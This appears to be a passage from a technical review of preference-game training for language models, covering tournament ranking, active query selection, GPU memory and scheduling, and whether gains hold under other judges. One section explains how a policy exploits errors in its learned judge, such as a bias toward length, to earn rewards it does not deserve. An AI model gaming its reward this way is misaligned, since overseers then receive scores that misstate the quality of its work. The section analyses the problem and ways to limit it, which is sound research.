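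Zhang and colleagues argue that this breaks down as the policy improves. The scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and in the example they examined, repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as scores for different responses. Dividing by a small standard deviation then magnifies the noise. If real differences and noise have equal variance, half the variance of the training signal is noise.

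ArenaRL instead has a language model, Qwen3-Max, compare two complete attempts at a task, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer. The judge scores both attempts in each order, and ArenaRL adds up the scores. It then ranks a group of $N$ attempts as follows:

1. Compare $N-1$ sampled attempts with the anchor and rank the whole group by the results.
2. Draw up a knockout in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second-last, and so on, so that the strongest attempts are unlikely to meet early.
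3. Rank the attempts by how far they get, and separate those that lost in the same round by their average scores.

Each attempt earns a reward of $1 - \text{rank}/(N-1)$, with rank 0 for the winner, and the update normalizes these rewards within the group. In a group of 16, the winner is always 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The update therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but noise is still a problem. If all 16 attempts are equally good, ArenaRL still rewards one strongly and penalizes another just as strongly. The method therefore helps only if the judge is better at comparing attempts than at scoring them one by one.

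Zhang and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on examples. They compared five ways of ranking groups of eight attempts on 250 travel-planning tasks. A Swiss system pairs attempts with equal records in each round, and double elimination removes an attempt after two losses. The win rates are percentages, measured against reference solutions from stronger models.

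| Ranking scheme | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 16.4 |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded knockout came within 0.4 points of the win rate from judging all pairs, using half as many comparisons. But a win rate near 30% on 250 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs. The results suggest that a full round of comparisons is unnecessary. They are too noisy to show that seeding beats random pairing, and even the anchor's 5-point deficit is uncertain.

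Larger groups helped much more. With the seeded knockout, the win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for eight and 41.8% for sixteen. A group of sixteen takes 30 comparisons, each run in both orders, so it needs 60 calls to the judge. Scoring each attempt once takes 16.

GRPO reached only 16.4% on the same travel tasks, no better than the model before reinforcement learning. On 100 research tasks, ArenaRL produced a valid answer 99% of the time, compared with 17% for GRPO. When they produced valid answers, ArenaRL won 64.3% of the time and GRPO won 25.2%, though GRPO's win rate is based on only about 17 tasks.

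These differences are too large to be chance, but tournaments may not explain all of them. Zhang and colleagues used the same judge and rubrics for GRPO but showed the judge only the final answers. For ArenaRL, the judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls, and the final evaluation covered the reasoning too. A fair test of ranking would show the judge the same material under both methods.

Zhang and colleagues also describe two related methods. Writing-Zero compares each response with a randomly chosen reference and records only whether it is better or worse. Pref-GRPO, which Yibin Wang and colleagues published in 2025 for image generation, uses win rates from all pairs. Its reward is close to the win rate that self-play needs, since the opponents are other responses sampled from the current policy. ArenaRL keeps only the ranking of the responses, so it doesn't estimate the payoff of the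 preference game.

### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Tournaments reduce the number of queries per prompt. Another way to reduce queries is to ask only about pairs whose verdict would teach the learner something, which Dwaracherla and colleagues tried in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that uncertainty-guided queries significantly improved the reward model in the 2024 study, but that the language model writing the responses stayed fixed throughout. It also reports that earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of queries by a factor of two to five, on a much narrower range of prompts than its own.

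Their study updates both the policy and the reward model as verdicts come in. For each prompt, the current policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small output networks, each of which predicts the outcome of every pair. The algorithm then selects the pair with the largest variance among those predictions to receive a verdict.

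This variance measures uncertainty in the reward model's prediction, not how evenly raters split. If all 100 networks predict that raters will split evenly, the variance is zero, and another verdict would add little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 40 points and one verdict is very informative. In one example, the task was to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" against "Neutral."

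The 100 networks share one large model and add less than 5% to its parameters. Each combines a fixed random part with a trained part, so their predictions differ at first and converge where there is enough data. In effect, this is BENPO's search for the most uncertain response, limited to the 16 that the policy generated. It can skip wasteful comparisons, but it can't find a kind of response that the policy never gives.

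With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched a standard offline pipeline that used 200,000, all between responses from the initial model. This tenfold reduction does not come from active selection alone, since an online version that asked about random pairs also did much better than the offline pipeline. Active selection is more fairly measured against that online version, but Asghari and colleagues report the reduction only relative to offline training.

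They also project that a million online verdicts would match a billion offline ones. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one verdict each, so the projection extends the online curve by a factor of 5 and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. The fitted curves have the form $1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of verdicts. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 verdicts to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the offline one. The projection depends on both exponents staying constant far beyond the data.

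All of these verdicts came from a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices, which simulated a human rater using the Bradley-Terry formula. The same simulator measured the final win rates. Its preferences have no cycles, and it does not favor the first response. With general preferences, each verdict would provide less information about other pairs, so the savings might well be smaller.

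Much of the efficiency comes from having a reward model, which can score pairs that the rater never saw. Each batch of 64 verdicts therefore supports policy updates on 512 ordered pairs from 128 prompts. Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results by updating the policy directly from verdicts. INPO and DENPO update the policy this way, which suggests that they may be a poor choice when verdicts come from people. Adding active selection to INPO would also break its single-verdict shortcut, which needs independent draws. A pairwise preference model with many output networks would avoid both problems but would require fitting another model.

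Theoretical results are mixed on whether to select pairs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) observes that existing guarantees for optimistic methods depend exponentially on some parameters, and proposes a sampling scheme whose regret grows only polynomially in all of them. The greedy method of Wu and colleagues does not select pairs, but its guarantee is not very informative at the small β used in published runs.

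### How a policy exploits its judge

Collecting fewer comparisons means relying more on a learned preference model, and optimization favors the responses that model overrates. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, but the model's estimate of each response's win rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The most overrated response then appears to win about 62.5% of the time, though its true win rate is 50%. If the reference policy gives each response the same probability, a policy that always gives the most overrated one has a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from it. At β = 0.0025, the penalty is only about 0.01, far less than the apparent gain of 0.125. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.46, more than the gain, so the policy would shift only partly toward that response.

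In practice, judges' errors are rarely random. A judge biased toward length overrates long responses on every prompt, so training can teach the model to write long responses in general. Showing the judge both responses in each order doesn't remove this bias, because the order doesn't affect their length.

If the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, people can label those responses, and the next reward model can correct its estimate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes this as a potential way to reduce overoptimisation, since each new reward model trains on the kind of response that the current policy gives. It also compares training on only the latest round of labels, on all labels collected so far, and on a sample from every round that keeps the dataset the same size. If each round adds the same number of labels, ten rounds of training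 on all of them take as much training as 55 rounds on new labels alone. But a reward model that trains only on new labels may again overrate responses that earlier labels had marked down, and the policy can then return to them.

Fresh labels help only if they come from a better judge than the one the policy is exploiting. In the INPO and DENPO experiments, the oracle was a fixed learned model, so labels on new responses repeat its mistakes, and more queries let the policy learn those mistakes more precisely. In Asghari and colleagues' study, a much larger model supplied the labels, so the small reward model could learn from its errors. Errors in the larger model would still go unnoticed, because it also did the final scoring.

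Even then, new labels may not prevent a collapse. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms, which get labels on current responses throughout training, improve for a while and then "tank". Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint reduced the decline but gave worse results than their own fix, which adds a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. This slightly raises the likelihood of the model's own responses, whether they won or lost, much like the stabilizing term in DENPO's loss. Because such a small change prevented the collapse, unstable optimization seems a more likely cause than an exploited reward model, but they did not test this.

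Pairs chosen by the explorer should in principle reveal exploitable errors sooner, because the 100 output networks are likely to disagree most about unfamiliar responses, where a reward model is also most likely to be wrong. But all 100 networks use the same internal features from one shared model. If those features make long answers look good, the networks can all make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to prompt a comparison. DENPO's explorer can expose a bad habit early, but the comparison helps only if the judge recognizes the habit as bad.

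None of these experiments tests the defense directly. A direct test would need two runs with the same number of human labels, one on randomly chosen pairs and one on explorer-chosen pairs. A separate group of people would then judge the responses that each learned model rates most highly.

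## What does a training round demand of memory, generation and scheduling?

Besides the judge, a round of a preference game has to run the policy being trained, frozen copies to measure it against, and sometimes a second policy to supply opponents. At 8 billion parameters, roughly the size used in most of the recent experiments, these models don't all fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so an engineer has to decide which of them to keep in memory, and when.

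### One round, step by step

Take INPO as Nan and colleagues ran it, on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB of memory each. A round goes as follows:

1. Load 20,000 prompts.
2. Generate eight responses to each prompt from the current policy $\pi_t$, each at most 512 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Query the oracle, in this case an 8-billion-parameter reward model.
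4. Build pairs and keep the 70% with the largest difference in reward.
5. Compute the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair under the reference policy and under $\pi_t$.
6. Update the policy. One pass through the data took 109 optimizer steps, which fits one pair per prompt and batches of 128 pairs.
7. Publish the new weights to the program that generates the next round's responses.

During training, the model processes a finished response all at once, but during generation it produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each token. On an H100, that read takes about 5 milliseconds for a model of this size, which limits a single response to about 200 tokens per second. Generating hundreds of responses in parallel increases total throughput, because they can all share each read of the weights.

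### What fits in memory

A frozen model needs only its weights. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, 8 billion parameters take 16 GB.

Training a model takes about eight times as much memory as storing its 16-bit weights. With Adam, the usual optimizer, a standard setup uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, and 4 each for running averages of the gradient and of its square. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that comes to 128 GB, which is too much for a single H100, so the eight GPUs split it and store 16 GB each.

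The 32-bit copy of the weights is worth the memory here because it preserves very small updates. At Nan and colleagues' learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Adam typically moves a weight by about a millionth per step. For weights near 0.02, the common 16-bit format (bfloat16) can only represent values about 0.00012 apart, so it would round nearly all of these changes away.

| Model | Job | Memory while in use | When it can leave memory |
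|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | learns from the pairs | 128 GB | after its training stage |
| Sampling copy | generates responses | 16 GB plus a cache | during training |
| Reference policy | anchors the update | 16 GB | after scoring the pairs |
| Previous policy | anchors the update | 16 GB | after scoring the pairs |
| Explorer | supplies responses to test | 16 GB, or 128 GB in training | outside its own stages |
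| Judge | compares responses | 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model | after the last verdict |

Keeping everything loaded while also training the explorer takes 320 GB, half the machine's memory. If all the models had 70 billion parameters, the same setup would take 2,800 GB, more than four such machines hold.

Unused memory is still useful because generation needs a cache. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores about 131 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token it has processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text to generate each new token. With 60 GB free, one GPU can cache about 460,000 tokens, enough for more than 600 full-length responses with 200-token prompts. Each idle 16 GB model on that GPU reduces this capacity by about 170 responses.

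### Replacing frozen models with stored numbers

The reference policy and the previous policy enter INPO's loss only through log-probabilities, and these don't change during a round. The loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - c\Big)^2\right], \qquad c = \frac{\eta}{2} + \eta\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} + (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y^+)}{\pi_t(y^-)}.$$

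The program runs both frozen models once on each pair and stores $c$. It can then unload both models before training starts. For 14,000 pairs, this replaces 32 GB of weights in memory with 56 kilobytes of stored numbers. It saves no computation if training passes through the data only once, since each frozen model would have processed each pair once anyway.

DENPO allows the same shortcut because the frozen models enter its learner's loss in the same way. The explorer's loss needs the previous policy's log-probabilities, which the learner's stage has already computed, and a label for each pair, which takes one pass through the newly trained learner. If DENPO trains the learner and the explorer one after the other, it never has to hold two 128 GB models at once.

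Some online DPO runs need only one frozen model. In *Humanline* (2025), each round loads both the policy and the reference policy from the last checkpoint, so the reference and the previous policy are the same model. But training then no longer keeps the policy close to the original model.

The shortcut doesn't work for Nash-MD-PG, the practical version of Nash-MD, because it generates new responses for every gradient step. The reference policy must score each response and helps generate the opponent's responses, so its 16 GB stay in memory throughout.

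Nash-MD-PG avoids storing a frozen copy of the current policy. The theoretical algorithm would need one because it keeps the mixed opponent fixed until the learner has found its best reply. Munos and colleagues instead take one gradient step and then refresh the opponent. They show that for a single step, a KL penalty towards the mixture has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as a penalty towards the reference policy.

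### Sampling from the geometric mixture

Since nobody can sample exactly from Nash-MD's geometric mixture, Munos and colleagues mix the two models' predictions for one token at a time, with weight $w$ on the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi(y_n \mid y_{<n}) = \frac{\pi(y_n \mid y_{<n})^{1-w}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n \mid y_{<n})^{w}}{Z(y_{<n})}.$$

Here $y_{<n}$ is the text so far, including the prompt, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over the vocabulary. In practice the program takes a weighted average of the two models' logits and samples from the result.

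Mixing token by token gives a different distribution from the mixture in the theorem. The theorem's mixture divides every response's weight by the same constant, while the token-by-token version divides each response's weight by its own product of $Z$ values. $Z$ equals 1 where the models give the same next-token probabilities and is smaller where they differ. The theorem's mixture therefore puts less probability on openings that lead to such differences, whereas a sampler that mixes only the next token can't account for differences later in the response.

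Suppose the current policy and the reference policy both begin with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes" they agree completely, but after "No" the current policy continues one way 99% of the time and the reference policy continues the other way 99% of the time. With $w = 0.125$, the true mixture begins with "Yes" 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the token-by-token version.

Small disagreements add up over a long response. If $Z$ is 0.995 at every token of one 200-token response and 0.99 at every token of another, the token-by-token version makes the second response 2.7 times too likely relative to the first. Munos and colleagues leave analysis of this difference to future work. They got good results at $w = 0.125$ with the approximate opponent, so the approximation can't ruin training, but those results aren't evidence about the true mixture.

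Both models have to run for every token that the opponent writes, each with its own cache. A pair of equally long responses takes three model runs per token position instead of two, or about 50% more generation work. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole response would avoid the extra work, but it gives an ordinary average of the two policies, which Nash-MD's proof doesn't cover.

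### Why the average of past policies is impractical

Rosset and colleagues note that several guarantees, including SPO's, apply to the average of all the policies in a run. To use this average, a developer has to store every policy, pick one at random for each prompt, and generate the whole response with it.

Three rounds produce only 48 GB of checkpoints, but none of the guarantees is strong after three rounds. Even in a game with just three responses, ONPO's bound guarantees a duality gap of 0.05 for the average policy only after 84 rounds. Checkpoints from 84 rounds take up 1,344 GB, so the weights alone would fill 17 H100s. The corresponding figure for ordinary mirror descent is 7,000 rounds, or 112 TB of weights. Disks can hold that much, but the developer would also have to test 7,000 models before release.

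Nash-EMA keeps only one extra copy of the weights, which holds their moving average. That copy takes 32 GB because it needs more than 16-bit precision, since the small change at each step would be lost to rounding in 16-bit.

### What a round costs on eight H100s

Nan and colleagues measured the cost of a round for three methods, using one training run of each:

| | XPO | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
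| Responses per prompt | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Tokens generated | 100 million | 54 million | 68 million |
| Training stages | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimizer steps | 217 | 109 | 311 |
| Hours | 1.57 | 0.90 | 1.99 |
| GPU-hours | 12.5 | 7.2 | 15.9 |

Nan and colleagues' figures for INPO, a standard iterative method, contradict their claim that a round of DENPO requires about the same resources as a round of such methods.

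Most of DENPO's extra time over INPO probably goes into training. DENPO generates only 26% more tokens but takes 2.9 times as many optimizer steps, because it has two stages and doesn't discard 30% of the pairs as INPO does. If time depended only on tokens and steps, the figures for the two methods would imply about 0.053 GPU-hours per million tokens and 0.040 per step. Training would then account for 12.3 of DENPO's 15.9 GPU-hours and 4.3 of INPO's 7.2. This split is rough, since it ignores judging, loading and saving, and the same rates predict 13.9 GPU-hours for XPO, which is 11% too high.

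Generation doesn't seem to be the bottleneck here, perhaps because the responses are so short, although people often describe it as the bottleneck of such training. It could easily become one with responses of many thousands of tokens, as in training for mathematical reasoning.

DENPO's responses are also longer, averaging about 425 tokens compared with 337 for INPO. The limit was 512 tokens, so many of DENPO's responses must have come close to it, and some were probably cut off.

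### Large rounds keep the hardware busy

The GPU-hours above are eight times the elapsed hours, so they include any time a GPU was idle. The amount of idle time depends on how often training has to wait for generation.

In synchronous training, an update can't start until every response in its batch is complete. Suppose each update used 128 new prompts with eight responses each. All 1,024 responses would fit in memory and start together. If they averaged 337 tokens and the longest had 512, about a third of the generation slots would be empty on average while the batch ran. With 160,000 responses in a round, the generator can fill each free slot with the next prompt, so slots are empty only at the end of the round.

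Rosset and colleagues favor large rounds for a similar reason. In their "batched on-policy" approach, each round collects a whole dataset from the current policy and then trains on it, possibly several times. They present this as a compromise between offline training, which never collects new responses, and purely on-policy training, which updates after each small batch.

Large rounds suit human raters even better. Munos and colleagues point out that Nash-MD-PG can use human verdicts without a preference model, but only if raters are available as soon as the responses are generated. With 100 raters who take a minute per comparison, the 160,000 verdicts in a round of DENPO would take almost 27 hours. The GPUs could do other work during that time, whereas with continuous updates they would have to wait for the raters at every step.

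### How often does the generator need new weights?

The drawback of a large round is that the policy changes while its training data stay the same. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of optimizer steps $s$ between updates of the generator's weights. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, and offline training never updates the generator.

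They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model on 32 H200 GPUs, with eight more for generation in the single-task runs. One task was to follow ordinary user requests, with a reward model as the judge. The other was mathematics, where a program checked the answers. They also ran GRPO with $s = 1$. All figures are percentages, and dashes mark settings without a reported result:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Math500 |
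|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | – |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 58.1–58.7 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 | 58.1–58.7 |

On both tasks, offline DPO did clearly worse than every method that collected new responses. Among those methods, updating the generator more often made little difference, and scores didn't change in a consistent direction, since $s = 10$ did better than $s = 5$ on AlpacaEval 2. Reported standard errors were 1.0 to 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 to 1.3 on Math500.

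The 28-point gap between offline DPO and $s = 10$ on AlpacaEval 2 may overstate the harm of old data. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, so offline DPO must have trained on the same answers repeatedly, while the other methods got new answers to the same prompts.

INPO takes 109 steps per round, which is close to $s = 100$. At that setting, semi-online DPO did as well as online DPO on mathematics, which suggests that INPO and DENPO lose little by working in large rounds. But mathematics has answers that a program can check. The chat task is more like a preference game, and Lanchantin and colleagues report no results on it between $s = 10$ and offline training.

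### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training removes the wait by having one group of GPUs generate responses continuously while another trains and periodically sends the first group new weights. If generation and training take equally long, this can halve the total time. *Humanline* describes this arrangement as typical for large distributed runs, citing work by Noukhovitch and colleagues on asynchronous preference training.

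The responses are then slightly out of date when training uses them. *DORA* (2026) presents an asynchronous training system in which the policy that wrote a response may be at most $K$ versions older than the policy in training. A small $K$ keeps the data fresh but makes the two groups of GPUs wait for each other more often.

Reports differ on how much staleness harms training. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) found that training with methods meant for fresh data was stable when the workers got new weights every one to four updates. In *LlamaRL* (2025), stale data had a negligible effect once the training loss corrected for it. But *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that two widely used methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, perform worse when responses are many updates old.

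These methods correct for old data by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. The problem is that a few responses get enormous weights as the two policies diverge. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 368 fresh ones. With a standard deviation of 2, they carry only as much as about 18. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when this effective sample size falls and choose a baseline that reduces the remaining noise. They report stable training with responses up to 128 updates old.

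Other objectives are designed to work with old data. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple method of this kind matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples. DPO's loss also has no importance weights, so a few extreme responses can't dominate an update through them. That may be why Lanchantin and colleagues could raise $s$ to 100 without visible damage.

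### When the opponent is out of date

None of these experiments involves a preference game. Old data cause an additional problem in such games because the responses also serve as the opponent, so a learner that trains on old responses is training against a policy that has since changed.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much this can matter. Suppose the learner follows mirror descent with β = 0.1, but measures win rates against its own policy from $k$ updates ago. Linearizing around the equilibrium gives the largest step size at which training still settles:

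| Age of the opponent, in updates | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.29 |

A delay of one update cuts the largest stable step size by more than half. The delay adds to the circling that self-play already produces, and it matters much less when preferences follow a consistent ranking. An asynchronous method that works well with a reward model could therefore be unstable with cyclic preferences.

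A synchronous round of INPO has no such delay, even though its last optimizer step uses data that are 108 steps old. Each round trains toward a single mirror descent update from $\pi_t$, the policy that generated the responses, and the stored target $c$ stays fixed until the round ends. The delay appears only if the generator starts on the next round's responses before the current round's training finishes, which would make the opponent one round old.

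In the asynchronous system in *Soft Policy Optimization*, each worker can sample from either the latest policy or the reference policy. Preference games could use this to create a mixed opponent without running two models for every token, for example by assigning one worker in eight to the reference policy. Other workers could run an explorer or an old checkpoint.

### What open software provides

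Hugging Face's *TRL*, an open-source library for training language models after pretraining, includes trainers for Nash-MD, XPO and online DPO. All three support vLLM, a program for fast text generation. The library's list of online trainers doesn't include INPO or DENPO, so developers who want to use those have to adapt another trainer or write their own.

Hugging Face marks all three trainers as experimental, and its *TRL documentation* says the programming interface for XPO may change without notice. The documentation's example trains a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which would take about 8 GB with the Adam setup above. The example shows that the code runs, but an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 times the memory and has to be split across GPUs.

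The stable part of the library covers supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, and the reinforcement-learning methods GRPO and RLOO. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* explains that a method becomes stable when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. The experimental label on Nash-MD and XPO therefore reflects demand more than whether the methods work.

Asynchronous training is newer still. The examples in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* include an experimental trainer that runs GRPO with generation on a separate server, and a similar one for distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's outputs. An asynchronous preference game would need a different loss function and a record of which version of which policy generated each response, because the win rates depend on it.

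## Do the gains hold for larger models, other judges and real people?

INPO, SPPO, ONPO, MPO, COMAL and EGPO have all improved language models by some automatic measure. The runs in the table below used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Other models, not people, provided the preference judgments for training and evaluated the results. An asterisk marks an oracle built from scalar reward models. Pairs of scores in the last column are win rates on AlpacaEval.

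| Method | Base model | Training prompts | Training oracle | Judge | Result against the strongest reward-based baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Llama 3, 8B | 3 rounds of 20,000 | reward model* | GPT-4 Turbo | 37.6 against 28.3 for iterative DPO |
| INPO | Llama 3, 8B | 3 rounds of 20,000 | preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.6 against 28.5 for iterative DPO |
| SPPO | Llama 3, 8B | 3 rounds of 20,000 | preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 32.8 against 28.5 for iterative DPO |
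| ONPO | Mistral, 7B | 3 rounds | preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.8 against 32.0 for iterative DPO |
| ONPO | Llama 3, 8B | 5 rounds of 20,000 | preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 48.6 against 28.3 for iterative DPO |
| MPO | Gemma, 2B | 3 rounds of safety prompts | preference model | GPT-4o and a cost model | no such baseline |
| MPO | Llama 3, 8B | 4 rounds of 7,500 | preference model | MixEval-Hard, a mix of existing test questions | ahead of iterative DPO and PPO |
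| COMAL | Llama 3, 8B | 18 rounds of 10,000 | two reward models* | the training oracle and GPT-4 | 53.5 against 48.6 for one pass of DPO |
| COMAL | Qwen2.5, 7B | 18 rounds of 10,000 | two reward models* | the training oracle and GPT-4 | 42.2 against 34.8 for one pass of DPO |
| EGPO | Gemma 2, 2B | 10 passes over safety prompts | preference model | the training oracle | no such baseline |

PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for maximizing a learned reward. The SPPO row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran SPPO with the same base model, prompts and preference model as INPO. The lead was smaller in the SPPO paper, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), where a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SPPO scored 28.5 and Snorkel's DPO version of Mistral scored 26.4. With 805 prompts, that difference is about one standard error.

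### How much of the gain depends on cycles?

A scalar reward model can't express cyclic preferences, so any lead INPO has when trained with one must come from something other than handling cycles. With the reward model, INPO led iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. With the preference model, which can express cycles, the leads were 14.1 and 8.2 points, so INPO's advantage wasn't consistently larger. INPO's squared loss or its anchor to the previous policy could explain why it leads with both models.

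COMAL's oracle looks more promising, because Liu and colleagues averaged the verdicts of two reward models to imitate disagreement among raters. But an equal mixture of two Bradley-Terry models can't produce a majority cycle either. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two models' score differences between a pair of responses. Since $\sigma(-b) = 1 - \sigma(b)$,

$$\tfrac12 \sigma(a) + \tfrac12 \sigma(b) > \tfrac12 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad a + b > 0.$$

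In any pair, the response with the higher total score wins more than half the time. Without a KL penalty, always giving the response with the highest total is a Nash policy, and a developer could reach it by maximizing the sum of the two rewards. Three equally weighted reward models, however, could produce a cycle of preferences.

The other runs in the table used preference models that can express cycles, but that doesn't mean cycles occurred. Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive behavior in their EGPO experiment. MPO won 70–72% of its comparisons against the reference policy, slightly less than Nash-MD's 73%, yet it beat Nash-MD in 51–54% of direct comparisons. This is not a cycle, because all the matches fit one ranking, which from best to worst is EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent and the reference policy.

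The same pattern can occur when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Suppose the reference answer scores 0, a steady policy always scores 1, and an erratic policy scores 5 on 60% of prompts and −5 on the rest. The steady policy beats the reference 73% of the time and the erratic one only 60%, but the erratic policy beats the steady one 59% of the time. COMAL's Llama results look similar. COMAL had a lower win rate against the starting model than the best INPO, DPO and IPO runs, but beat all of them directly. Benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent can miss differences like these.

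### Judges that favor length or style

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length by fitting a statistical model to the judge's choices and predicting the win rate for answers of equal length. In *S-SPPO* (2026), which adds a calibration step to SPPO to keep training from collapsing, the correction lowers the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 52.2% to 47.5%. The INPO and ONPO scores in the table are already corrected, so length alone probably doesn't explain them. The correction doesn't cover other features of style, such as headings, lists or a confident tone.

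Comparisons with much stronger models suggest that AlpacaEval 2 overstates the gains. INPO's 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.6 on AlpacaEval 2, above Claude 3 Opus at 40.5, but on Arena-Hard the same model scored 37.8 and Claude scored 60.4. Zhang and colleagues, in the ONPO paper, defend AlpacaEval 2 by pointing to its 0.98 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. That correlation describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained over several rounds to score well with an automatic judge.

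ONPO's lead over iterative DPO depends heavily on the benchmark. With Llama 3, the lead was 20.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, 4.5 on Arena-Hard and 0.06 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

Tests with known answers don't depend on a judge's preferences. INPO beat iterative DPO by an average of 1.2 points across six such tests. Nearly all of that lead came from instruction following and a test of common misconceptions, and INPO was half a point behind on grade-school mathematics. ONPO's Mistral model led iterative DPO by 1.1 points on a similar set of tests. MPO raised its Llama model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds. These tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning from earlier training, so small gains there don't rule out larger gains in helpfulness, but the evidence for large gains comes almost entirely from AI judges.

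### Training and evaluation judges with the same biases

Liu and colleagues used the training oracle as their main judge, which tests how well a method optimizes its stated objective. By that measure, COMAL beat iterative IPO 60% of the time with Llama and 57% with Qwen. They also ran benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge, and the order mostly reversed:

| Model and benchmark | One pass of DPO | Iterative IPO | INPO | COMAL |
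|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval | 48.6 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3, Arena-Hard | 33.0 | 43.8 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval | 34.8 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard | 54.3 | 64.5 | 62.2 | 63.0 |

Iterative IPO scores higher than COMAL in three of the four comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the Arena-Hard result with Llama. They used iterative IPO's best checkpoint but COMAL's last one, and the benchmark uses a fixed opponent. Both explanations are reasonable, but the differences are only 0.7 to 2.9 points in either direction. COMAL's clear advantage under the training oracle therefore became roughly a tie under another judge. Iterative methods still beat one pass of DPO under that judge.

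MPO's safety experiment gives better evidence that the gains hold under other judges. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma model with their own preference model, then evaluated it with GPT-4o and a separate cost model that rates how harmful a response is. After three rounds, GPT-4o preferred the trained model in 79.5% of cases and the starting model in 9.6%. The average cost on one set of prompts fell from 6.4 to −11.4, where lower means safer. The cost model may not be fully independent, because the preference model's training mixture appears to include safety data from the group that built the cost model. The experiment also had no reward-based baseline, so we can't tell from it whether the training worked because it was set up as a game.

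EGPO has not had a comparable test. Its best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, but the judge was the same model that judged responses during training. GPT-4 isn't entirely independent of the preference models either, since it labeled some of the most widely used open preference data.

### Baselines with less tuning

The baselines are the weakest part of these comparisons. In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues describe searching over five step sizes for ONPO but describe no such search for its competitors. They gave every method the same prompts and number of rounds, and ONPO's Mistral model beat the best baseline at every step size they plotted, from 67 to 200. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice of step size, but poor tuning of the baselines could still explain it.

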